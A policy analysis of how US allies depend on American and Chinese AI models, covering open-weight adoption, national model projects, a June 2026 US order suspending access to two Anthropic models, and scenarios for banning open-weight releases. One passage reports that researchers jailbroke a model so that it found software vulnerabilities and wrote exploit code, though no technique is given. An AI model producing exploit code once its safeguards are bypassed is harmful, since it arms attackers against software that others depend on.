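OpenRouter records how many tokens each model processes, which is closer to actual use. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Long reports in *Chinese Open Models Overtake America's With 41% of Downloads* that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in July, open or closed, all came from Chinese companies, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh. Long also reports that in June open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, an American platform for building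 websites and apps.

Popularity on OpenRouter can change within weeks. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27% of open-model traffic. Customers use the marketplace because it makes switching easy, so they are probably more interested in cheap new models than most businesses are. A German insurer that buys GPT directly from OpenAI does not appear in OpenRouter's figures, nor does a Danish hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers. The figures therefore probably overstate the Chinese share of AI use in allied countries, and they miss the users who depend least on any provider.

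Figures on companies are even less helpful. More than 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified Hugging Face accounts in March, but these are American companies, and a company can have an account without using open-weight models in its business. European surveys tend to cover AI in general. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts adoption of AI, open or closed, at 55% of European enterprises and 17% of small and medium-sized ones.

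### National model projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China. These projects aim to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. By June 2026, CNAS had listed 184 projects in 67 countries, and about 63 of the projects involved building or adapting models, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

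Twenty-five of the model projects disclose that they started from someone else's weights, and 14 of those used Llama. Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second, ahead of Qwen, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). This ranking is very different from the download charts, partly because many governments chose a base in 2023 or 2024, when Llama and Mistral were the obvious options.

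*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift essay by a co-author of the inventory, names several projects in allied countries. The table adds two projects from Japan, one from South Korea and one from Canada, and details of later versions.

| Project | Country | Weights it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Foundation Models | Denmark | Mistral |
| BgGPT | Bulgaria | Mistral, then Google's Gemma |
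| PLLuM | Poland | Mistral and Llama |
| Krikri | Greece | Llama |
| Swallow | Japan | Llama, for its best-known versions |
| ABEJA's Japanese models | Japan | Qwen |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | None |
| Command A | Canada | None |
| ALIA | Spain | None |
| Minerva | Italy | None |

The Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a national research institute, made Swallow by training Llama further on Japanese text. ABEJA, a Tokyo company, did the same with the Chinese model Qwen, with support from the economy ministry's GENIAC programme. CNAS found Qwen in public projects in five countries: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Japan is not among them, so CNAS probably missed some work in allied countries that builds on Chinese models.

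South Korea chose to avoid foreign weights. Its science ministry sponsored a contest among five teams to build a national model from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped one team, Naver Cloud, after it emerged that Naver's model used a ready-made Qwen component for processing images. SK Telecom, another contestant, trained its model, A.X K1, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days.

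Canada's efforts also centre on a domestic developer, Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Across all countries, about 40% of model projects now start from scratch. Two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS says all of them lag far behind the frontier.

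Public projects in allied countries would therefore lose less from a Chinese release ban than the download figures suggest. Ending releases by Meta, Google and Mistral would affect more of them. But the inventory counts announced projects regardless of how many people use them, and it omits uses that aren't presented as part of a national strategy, such as a city council installing Qwen.

### Why agencies and firms choose open weights

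One of the strongest reasons for allies to use open-weight models is to keep sensitive data under their own control. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well below the frontier, but CNAS reports that Ticino's version translates these documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. Switzerland is neutral, but a hospital in an allied country such as Denmark has the same need to protect its data if it uses AI to draft discharge letters. Some closed providers promise to process data within Europe, but the hospital would still have to send patient data to a service that someone else controls.

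A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. A hospital can spend months checking that a model summarises drug doses correctly and then keep that version, whereas the provider of a closed model may retire it a year later. Governments also worry about losing access abruptly. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that countries will seek assured access to foreign models while preparing domestic or modified open ones as a fallback. It says the American suspension of access that month strengthened their case for doing so.

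A more everyday reason to use open-weight models is language. Polish officials want a model that writes good administrative Polish, and fine-tuning an open-weight model on Polish documents costs a fraction of training a new one. Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune their models, but customers cannot run the fine-tuned models elsewhere.

Price matters most to firms with heavy use. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50, but list prices exaggerate the saving if the cheaper model needs more tokens for the same job. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, while Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, more than three times the price, according to ifeng. The saving applies to firms that buy access from a host. An agency with light use would probably pay more to run its own copy,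 because a large model needs expensive servers even when idle.

Closed models are still clearly better at some work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 13%. The Centre for Future Generations supports European open-weight developers but opposes a general requirement to use open models, because governments often need the best technology available.

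Official documents cite independence as a goal more often than they explain how open weights would help achieve it. The technical report on A.X K1, which South Korea's government helped to fund, says the model is meant to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" and reflect Korean language and culture. When PLLuM's training moved to a supercomputer in Kraków, Poland's national supercomputing competence centre wrote that developing AI on domestic machines would "safeguard digital sovereignty". The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. All three texts promote government programmes and hardly mention price, so they are better evidence of what officials want the public to hear than of why an agency chose a particular model.

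### What users of open weights still depend on

A Danish hospital that runs its own copy of Qwen would still want a newer model eventually, but it could wait longer than most developers. Hugging Face found that developers' interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average.

The hospital doesn't have to get the next model from the same company. BgGPT's developers, at a state-backed institute in Sofia, used Mistral for their first version in early 2024 and had moved to Gemma by the end of that year. They had to repeat the training but could reuse their Bulgarian texts. Switching works only while some developer still publishes good models, and that supply is uncertain even without a ban. Consensus Drift points out that Meta called Muse Spark, in its current form, "not suitable for open sourcing" and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. Meta has since published the smaller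 Muse Glimmer, but the 14 projects that began with Llama may need another supplier if they want a frontier model.

The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese weights uncritically replace one dependency with another. They would depend on Chinese developers for future versions, but a hospital that already has a copy of Qwen is much safer from losing access to its model than one that rents Claude or GPT.

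Almost every alternative runs on American chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's inventory and has a 92% share in an index of national language models (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*). The Kraków machine that trains Polish models "on domestic resources" contains 440 Nvidia superchips. Washington could stop Poland from buying more by refusing export licences, but the chips Poland already has would keep running. Losing access to new chips, like losing access to new models, would therefore hurt more with each year that passed.

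Renting computers is riskier than owning them. The EU has about 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has roughly 75%, according to the Centre for Future Generations. If the Danish hospital ran Qwen on an American company's cloud, a US government order could stop the service overnight. The hospital could then move the same weights to a European provider, if one had spare capacity, which it could not do with a closed model.

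Many organisations will need a provider because they lack the staff to run a model themselves. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for every vacancy in advanced AI engineering. Open weights also come without the security tools, compliance paperwork and support that OpenAI or Google sells with a closed model. A hospital with two overworked IT technicians may reasonably prefer to pay a host to run an open-weight model. The host could then cut off the hospital's access, but the hospital could buy access to the same model from another host.

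## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two American models

A hospital that rents a closed model cannot move it to another host if it loses access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The suspension is the closest thing to a natural experiment in allies' dependence on American models, although these models were so new that nobody had relied on them for long.

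### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Outlook Business reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

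On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (*Axios*, "Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos", 2026). Anthropic describes the organisations that regained access as American. A Danish analyst at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, but the Danish government could not.

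Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
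| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A few vetted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Vetted partners, but not yet the EU's cybersecurity agency |

### Why Americans lost access too

In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they are. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco.

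The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. It would have needed a licence to answer questions from a Danish engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, but not from a Danish colleague with a green card. The engineer's internet address and payment card could both be American, so they would not have shown that a licence was needed.

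With a few months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports and cut off only foreigners. A second such order might be worse for allies than the first, because American companies would have had time to prepare.

### The legal instrument

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither obviously fits a ban that includes all citizens of allies such as Denmark and Canada. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

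A harder problem for the government is that using a closed model may not involve an export at all. Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model counts as an export only if it "releases" controlled technology to them. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

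The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The distillation argument is more persuasive for a customer who sends millions of requests than for a hospital that wants a discharge letter rewritten.

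The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable counts as informational material. The government withdrew the order a week later. The legal doubts did not help customers in the meantime, because Anthropic complied with the order before objecting to it.

### The government's case

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. According to Anthropic, the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reports that the administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. According to The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, Trump's adviser David Sacks claimed that the company had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

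Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, makes such assessments.

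Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. If the bypass had unlocked those abilities, each day of delay would have given attackers more time. But the danger did not depend on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts. Officials seem to have used export law because it let them act that afternoon.

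The bypass now looks minor. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some officials reportedly came to a similar view. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a press report that these officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

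Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Ten days before the suspension order, Trump signed the executive order calling for the voluntary review of frontier models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Britain lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, although Anthropic said that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government had both helped test the model's safeguards before launch.

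No one was required to consider how the order would affect allies. Kessler told the committee that no interagency review took place, and that an "is informed" letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

### What foreign users lost

The best-documented loss abroad was that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, whose access to Mythos had not yet begun. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had pressed Anthropic to let Europeans use the model, which had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks rely on. Anthropic had just agreed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, but on 12 June the agency learned that it would not get access.

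On 1 July the European Commission said the invitation still had not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing the model about three months after Anthropic's offer, but did not have the newest version, 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). The order lasted 18 days, so it directly explains only about a fifth of that wait, and Techzine also mentions months of negotiations.

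The delay still mattered for security, because Zhipu published GLM-5.3 towards the end of those three months. By then, ENISA had lost most of its head start over attackers.

It is unclear whether Canada's national cybersecurity agency could still use the older Mythos Preview after the order. The agency had received the model on 2 June, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. Two American companies, Cisco and the security firm Dragos, told Bloomberg that they could still use it. Axios wrote that the loss of access had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities but gave no examples.

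The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). He was right that nobody in Britain could use it, but he was not reported to have named a hospital, and no hospital could have built much around a model in three days. A hospital that had tried Fable 5 on the Wednesday could have gone back to Opus 4.8 on the Friday night.

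For most businesses too, the quickest substitute was probably Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Both are American and closed, so access to them could also be revoked. According to Fortune (2026), European executives were less worried by this dispute than by the discovery that a foreign government could cut off tools they used every day, though this does not show that they changed suppliers.

It is unclear whether businesses used more open-weight or European models in those weeks. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the order, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the same month, and the new model would have attracted users anyway. Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter in July, but their share of open-model traffic there had been growing since well before the order.

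A good natural experiment also needs an unaffected comparison group. Americans lost the models too, so there were no American firms that kept Fable 5 to compare with the European firms that lost it. For the same reason, allied companies did not fall behind American competitors during the first two weeks. A gap in access opened only on 26 June, when some American organisations got Mythos 5 back and foreign ones did not.

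A longer or broader cut-off would have tested foreign dependence on American models much more severely. If the order had covered every Claude model, a hospital that had used Opus for a year would have had to rewrite its prompts and check a replacement's summaries of drug doses before trusting them. If it had also covered GPT and Gemini, the hospital would have needed a downloaded model or a European service. A downloaded model might have been adequate for discharge letters, but it could not have replaced Mythos 5 for finding flaws in bank software, because the best open-weight model in June was only about as good at hacking as closed models had been in February.

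### The reaction abroad

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, made his best-known remarks about the shutdown to reporters in Ireland on 14 June, before he reached the G7 summit in Evian, France, though he is often said to have warned G7 leaders about it. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify".

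Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, compared relying on a few AI models to the risks that built up before it (Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The comparison is useful for thinking about a long outage. Banks found in 2008 that they had all made similar bets, and companies that all build on the same two or three models would all stop working at the same time. But this could happen only after companies had come to depend on those models, and almost nobody depended on Fable 5.

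The European Commission objected mainly to being treated like everyone else. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that powerful models may need restrictions but challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". The timing was awkward for Washington because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

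Many politicians called the order a "kill switch". The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stressed the implications for defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Gomez sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial interest in customers worrying about their dependence on them.

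IAPP rejects the phrase "kill switch" and treats the episode as a security problem that the government handled badly. The order applied worldwide and was not aimed at Europe, which supports that reading. The motive makes no difference to a user who loses access, but it matters for predicting the next order, since a government that wanted to pressure Europe would have less reason to reverse itself after 18 days.

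At a G7 lunch on 17 June with Trump and other leaders, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada was in favour, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

The large spending plans that politicians mentioned that month came before the shutdown, so they cannot be results of it. The Commission had published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June. The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, with about €422 billion of investment expected over a decade, though the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada had also already announced its plan to help "middle powers" develop an alternative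 to the biggest AI companies. The order gave supporters of both plans a better argument, but it is harder to say whether it also gave them more money.

### Whether it could happen again

American businesses and lawmakers also disliked the order. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Google and Adobe, asked the administration to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Members of the House questioned what they called a significant new application of export control powers in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). This domestic pressure may have shortened the suspension, but it would be weaker if a future order did not affect American customers.

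The administration has kept open the option of further restrictions. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Kessler told Congress that developers who ignore the voluntary vetting scheme now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Officials had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to DW. A European company that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI's newest model could therefore have faced US government restrictions there too.

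## Where allies would turn after a ban

A European company that wants protection from orders like the one in June can run an open-weight model on its own servers. A ban would leave it fewer models to choose from. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri sees China's draft export list as a potential shift away from open weights, with implications for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on. In early November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers asked what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty.

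According to one argument, banning developers from publishing new frontier weights would make allies more dependent on foreign companies and governments. The copies that hospitals and ministries already run would fall behind the best closed models, and users who need something better would move to closed services, most of them American. A foreign company or government could then cut those users off.

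Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, the US government can suspend American developers' main products with little warning. The evidence is weaker that old copies of open-weight models keep working, that a ban by one government would leave other developers free to publish, and that allies have alternatives to American services.

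Users who did move would probably depend on very few suppliers. Three providers handle about 88% of American companies' working use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The figure may differ in allied countries. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

### How quickly old copies fall behind

A downloaded model doesn't get worse with age, but it falls further behind closed models as they improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models using data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The report found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore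 handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

If developers stopped publishing open weights, closed models' advantage in task length over an existing copy of an open model would be 1.74 × 2^(t/5.5) after t months, or about 8 times after one year, 36 after two and 163 after three. The effect on users would depend on their work, because task length matters a great deal for writing software but very little for translating a letter.

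Suppose a government agency has 100 AI workloads. It runs 60 on closed American services and 40 on its own copies of open-weight models, so 60% depend on access that can be revoked. Each year, when contracts come up for renewal, it decides whether to move any of the 40 to a closed service. The ten most demanding move once closed models can handle tasks five times as long as the agency's copies can. The next ten move when the ratio reaches 20, and the next ten when it reaches 100. The last ten are routine work, such as drafting letters, and never move.

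Without a ban, the agency could install a new open-weight model each year. Closed models' advantage would stay near 1.74 and the revocable share at 60%. The table shows what happens if releases stop. The fast-frontier case assumes Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, and the slow-frontier case assumes a doubling time of one year. The last column assumes that a developer outside the ban keeps publishing models that trail closed ones by 18 months.

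| Share of workloads on revocable access | Slow frontier, no new open models | Fast frontier, no new open models | Fast frontier, outside developer 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ban starts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After one year | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| After two years | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| After three years | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The outside developer makes a large difference even though its models are mediocre. Its newest model overtakes the agency's old copies after about 14 months. From then on, the advantage of closed models stays at roughly tenfold instead of growing, so the agency has no reason to move the second group of workloads. For an ally worried about dependence, a steady supply of mediocre open models may be more useful than one excellent model that nobody updates.

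These thresholds are invented, and a real agency might move its workloads earlier or later. Three-year contracts, for example, would delay the change under the fast frontier, keeping the share of workloads that depend on revocable access at 60% for three years before it jumped to 90%. New work could raise the share even if no old work moved. If the agency added 20 workloads that only closed models could handle, the share would rise to 80 of 120, or 67%.

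The share also doesn't measure how much harm a cut-off would do. An agency that moves its translation work to GPT can keep the old model on a disk, along with the instructions that made it work. If Washington suspended access to GPT, the agency could go back to the old model and accept worse translations for a while, as long as it still had a server and someone who knew how to run the model.

### A ban by Washington alone

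If the United States alone banned releases, allied users could still download new Chinese models such as GLM and Qwen, so few would have to move to closed services. American companies would lose influence to Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. An essay in Just Security argues that restricting technology can gain time but can no longer determine who leads, because developers on every continent now build on published weights.

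The allies most exposed to an American ban are those that want open weights but distrust Chinese ones. Consensus Drift reports that, as of January 2026, American companies had made nearly two-thirds of the base models disclosed by public AI projects outside the United States and China. Ukraine, a close partner though not a treaty ally, chose Google's Gemma for its national model. It explained why in its contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report: "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine would probably hesitate to switch to Qwen because of Beijing's ties to Moscow.

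In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote in *Geopolitical Considerations* that making weights available could strengthen cooperation with allies. It also warned that American restrictions might prompt other states to restrict open-source systems, splitting the internet into more and less open parts. At the time, allied governments usually chose Meta's Llama. An American ban would hurt allies less today, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

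The American supply of open models may shrink even without a ban. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, predicted in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that the company's generous funding for them would very likely end. Nvidia still has a commercial reason to fund them, since a market with many model developers is less likely to leave it dependent on a few large customers that design their own chips.

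An American ban would affect allies very differently if the United States also pressed them to keep Chinese models out, as it did with Huawei's equipment. The Pax Silica alliance already aims to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the State Department expanded the alliance in June, while companies were still dealing with the suspension of Fable 5. An ally that excluded Chinese models would have new open weights from neither country, and closed American services would be the easiest replacement.

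### A ban by Beijing alone

A Chinese ban would remove the strongest open-weight models and leave Gemma, Nemotron and Muse Glimmer. For translation and letter writing, an allied agency could switch to one of these and stay independent. For long software tasks, it would have to accept a weaker model or rent a better one.

A Danish hospital might rent access to a model from a Chinese company, since the October draft exempts access through APIs, AsiaOne reports. If officials also applied the restrictions to open releases, the hospital could send patient records to a server in China but could not run the same model on its own computers. Most hospitals would rather run the model themselves than send records to China.

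Some foreign customers might still get weights privately. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said companies could keep exporting restricted technologies if they complied with the rules. Of the draft's 40 new entries, 26 are restricted and 14 are prohibited. A large German manufacturer could perhaps license a restricted model and run it in Germany. Beijing would then decide which foreigners got the next version, whereas an open release is available to everyone.

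American allies would probably not be the first to be offered China's strong open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes several official documents that promise AI assistance to developing countries. It also cites a Chinese professor, Zhang Huibin, who is more explicit than officials about the conditions attached to Beijing's offer of such models as a "digital public good".

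A Chinese ban would also be an opportunity for American developers. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not leave open-weight development to China. If China banned them, Google or Meta could win over most of Qwen's users in allied countries with a model somewhat better than the ones they publish now. But they would need a reason to give it away, since both companies already earn money, or hope to, from stronger models that they keep closed.

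### A ban by both governments

The argument that a ban would make allies more dependent is strongest if the United States and China both stop releases. Users who wanted a new model they could run themselves would then have to rely on developers in countries such as France, South Korea and Canada, which are well behind American and Chinese developers.

Some open-weight models would still be released after a ban. According to Consensus Drift, 43 of the 50 public language-model projects in the January count had released weights or promised to. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea were all training models from scratch and aiming for the frontier. The essay suggests that a shortage of open models would make such projects more important, because other countries could build on them and governments that would have adapted Llama or Qwen might train their own models instead.

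European governments showed little sign in 2025 of moving to Mistral, which seems the obvious European replacement after a ban, even though European politicians often talked about sovereignty. After Poland announced PLLuM that February, no new public project in the inventory started from a Mistral model for the rest of the year. Spain, Switzerland and the EU-backed OpenEuroLLM project trained from scratch instead. Several small projects training separate models will find it harder to stay within 18 months of the frontier than one large project would.

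### The options compared

An allied government would have at least five choices after a joint ban, and most would use several of them together.

| Option | Cost | Security | Control | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American services | High for heavy use, but little to set up | Strong safeguards; data goes to the provider | The provider or Washington can end access overnight | The US government, through its AI export programme |
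| American weights licensed to allied governments and hosted on their soil | Licence fee, servers and physical security | Data stays in the country; every extra copy could leak | The current copy is hard to withdraw, but the next may not come | Washington's offer of locally controlled American technology comes closest |
| European or jointly funded open models | Hundreds of millions of dollars per frontier training run | Anyone can inspect them, and attackers can download them | High, including over the next version | European politicians and researchers; Canada has a related plan |
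| Closed Chinese services | Usually low | Data goes to a Chinese provider | The provider or Beijing can end access overnight | Chinese developers; Beijing's draft would allow it |
| Old weights | Servers and staff | Data stays in the country; no fixes from the developer | Nobody abroad can switch them off | Mostly a fallback, as in the Stanford workshop memo |

Closed American services are the default because users need few staff and no servers of their own. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at about 90% of the capability of American models, at a lower price.

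Washington is promoting this option. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies compete for federal support to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri warn in the essay that many countries would rather define AI sovereignty for themselves than accept Washington's definition, according to Boston Global Forum's summary, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

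In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Lawfare, 2026), Chavez points out that Washington offers partners control over how they deploy American technology, while many partners want to rely on it less. Chavez adds that governments are hedging in case Washington restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. An offer made in April has sounded less reassuring since June.

Licensing the weights themselves would give partners more of what they want. For example, Anthropic or OpenAI would install a frontier model in a Danish government data centre, and Danish staff would run it. Washington could block the next version, but it could not easily stop the copy already in use unless the developer had built in a remote lock. New data-centre projects in the EU, South Korea and Britain already provide for running foreign models locally. Running a model locally protects data, but an American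 company operating it would still have to obey an order from Washington.

Developers might refuse to license their weights to allied governments, because the weights are their most valuable secret and each new holder is another target for thieves. Suppose 20 governments held copies and each had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33% a year. A leak would undo much of the delay a joint ban was meant to achieve. Licensing to three or four governments with good security would be much safer, but it would annoy the others.

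Europe could afford to train its own model. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the chip time for South Korea's A.X K1 would cost $5 million to $8 million. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H200 chip-hours and cost roughly $210 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot to that, and the model would need a successor within a year or two. Getting several governments to agree on one laboratory may be harder than funding it, since each would want to host it.

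Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argues that Britain cannot rely on allies and should fix its funding for start-ups and build the full range of AI technology itself. That would include chips, which no European country can produce at the frontier on its own. A jointly funded model is a more modest aim and would address the part of the problem that became clear in June.

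An open-weight European frontier model would also revive the problem the ban was meant to solve, because criminals could download it. The participating governments could instead share the weights only among themselves. They would keep control of the model, but a hospital in Brazil could not use it, and the risk of leaks would be the same as with licensed American weights.

Closed Chinese services suit start-ups better than ministries. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that start-ups in Europe are shifting to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K3, largely because of price. Allied governments were wary of Chinese services well before that shift. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. A ministry that left an American service because Washington could switch it off would gain little by moving to one that Beijing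 could switch off.

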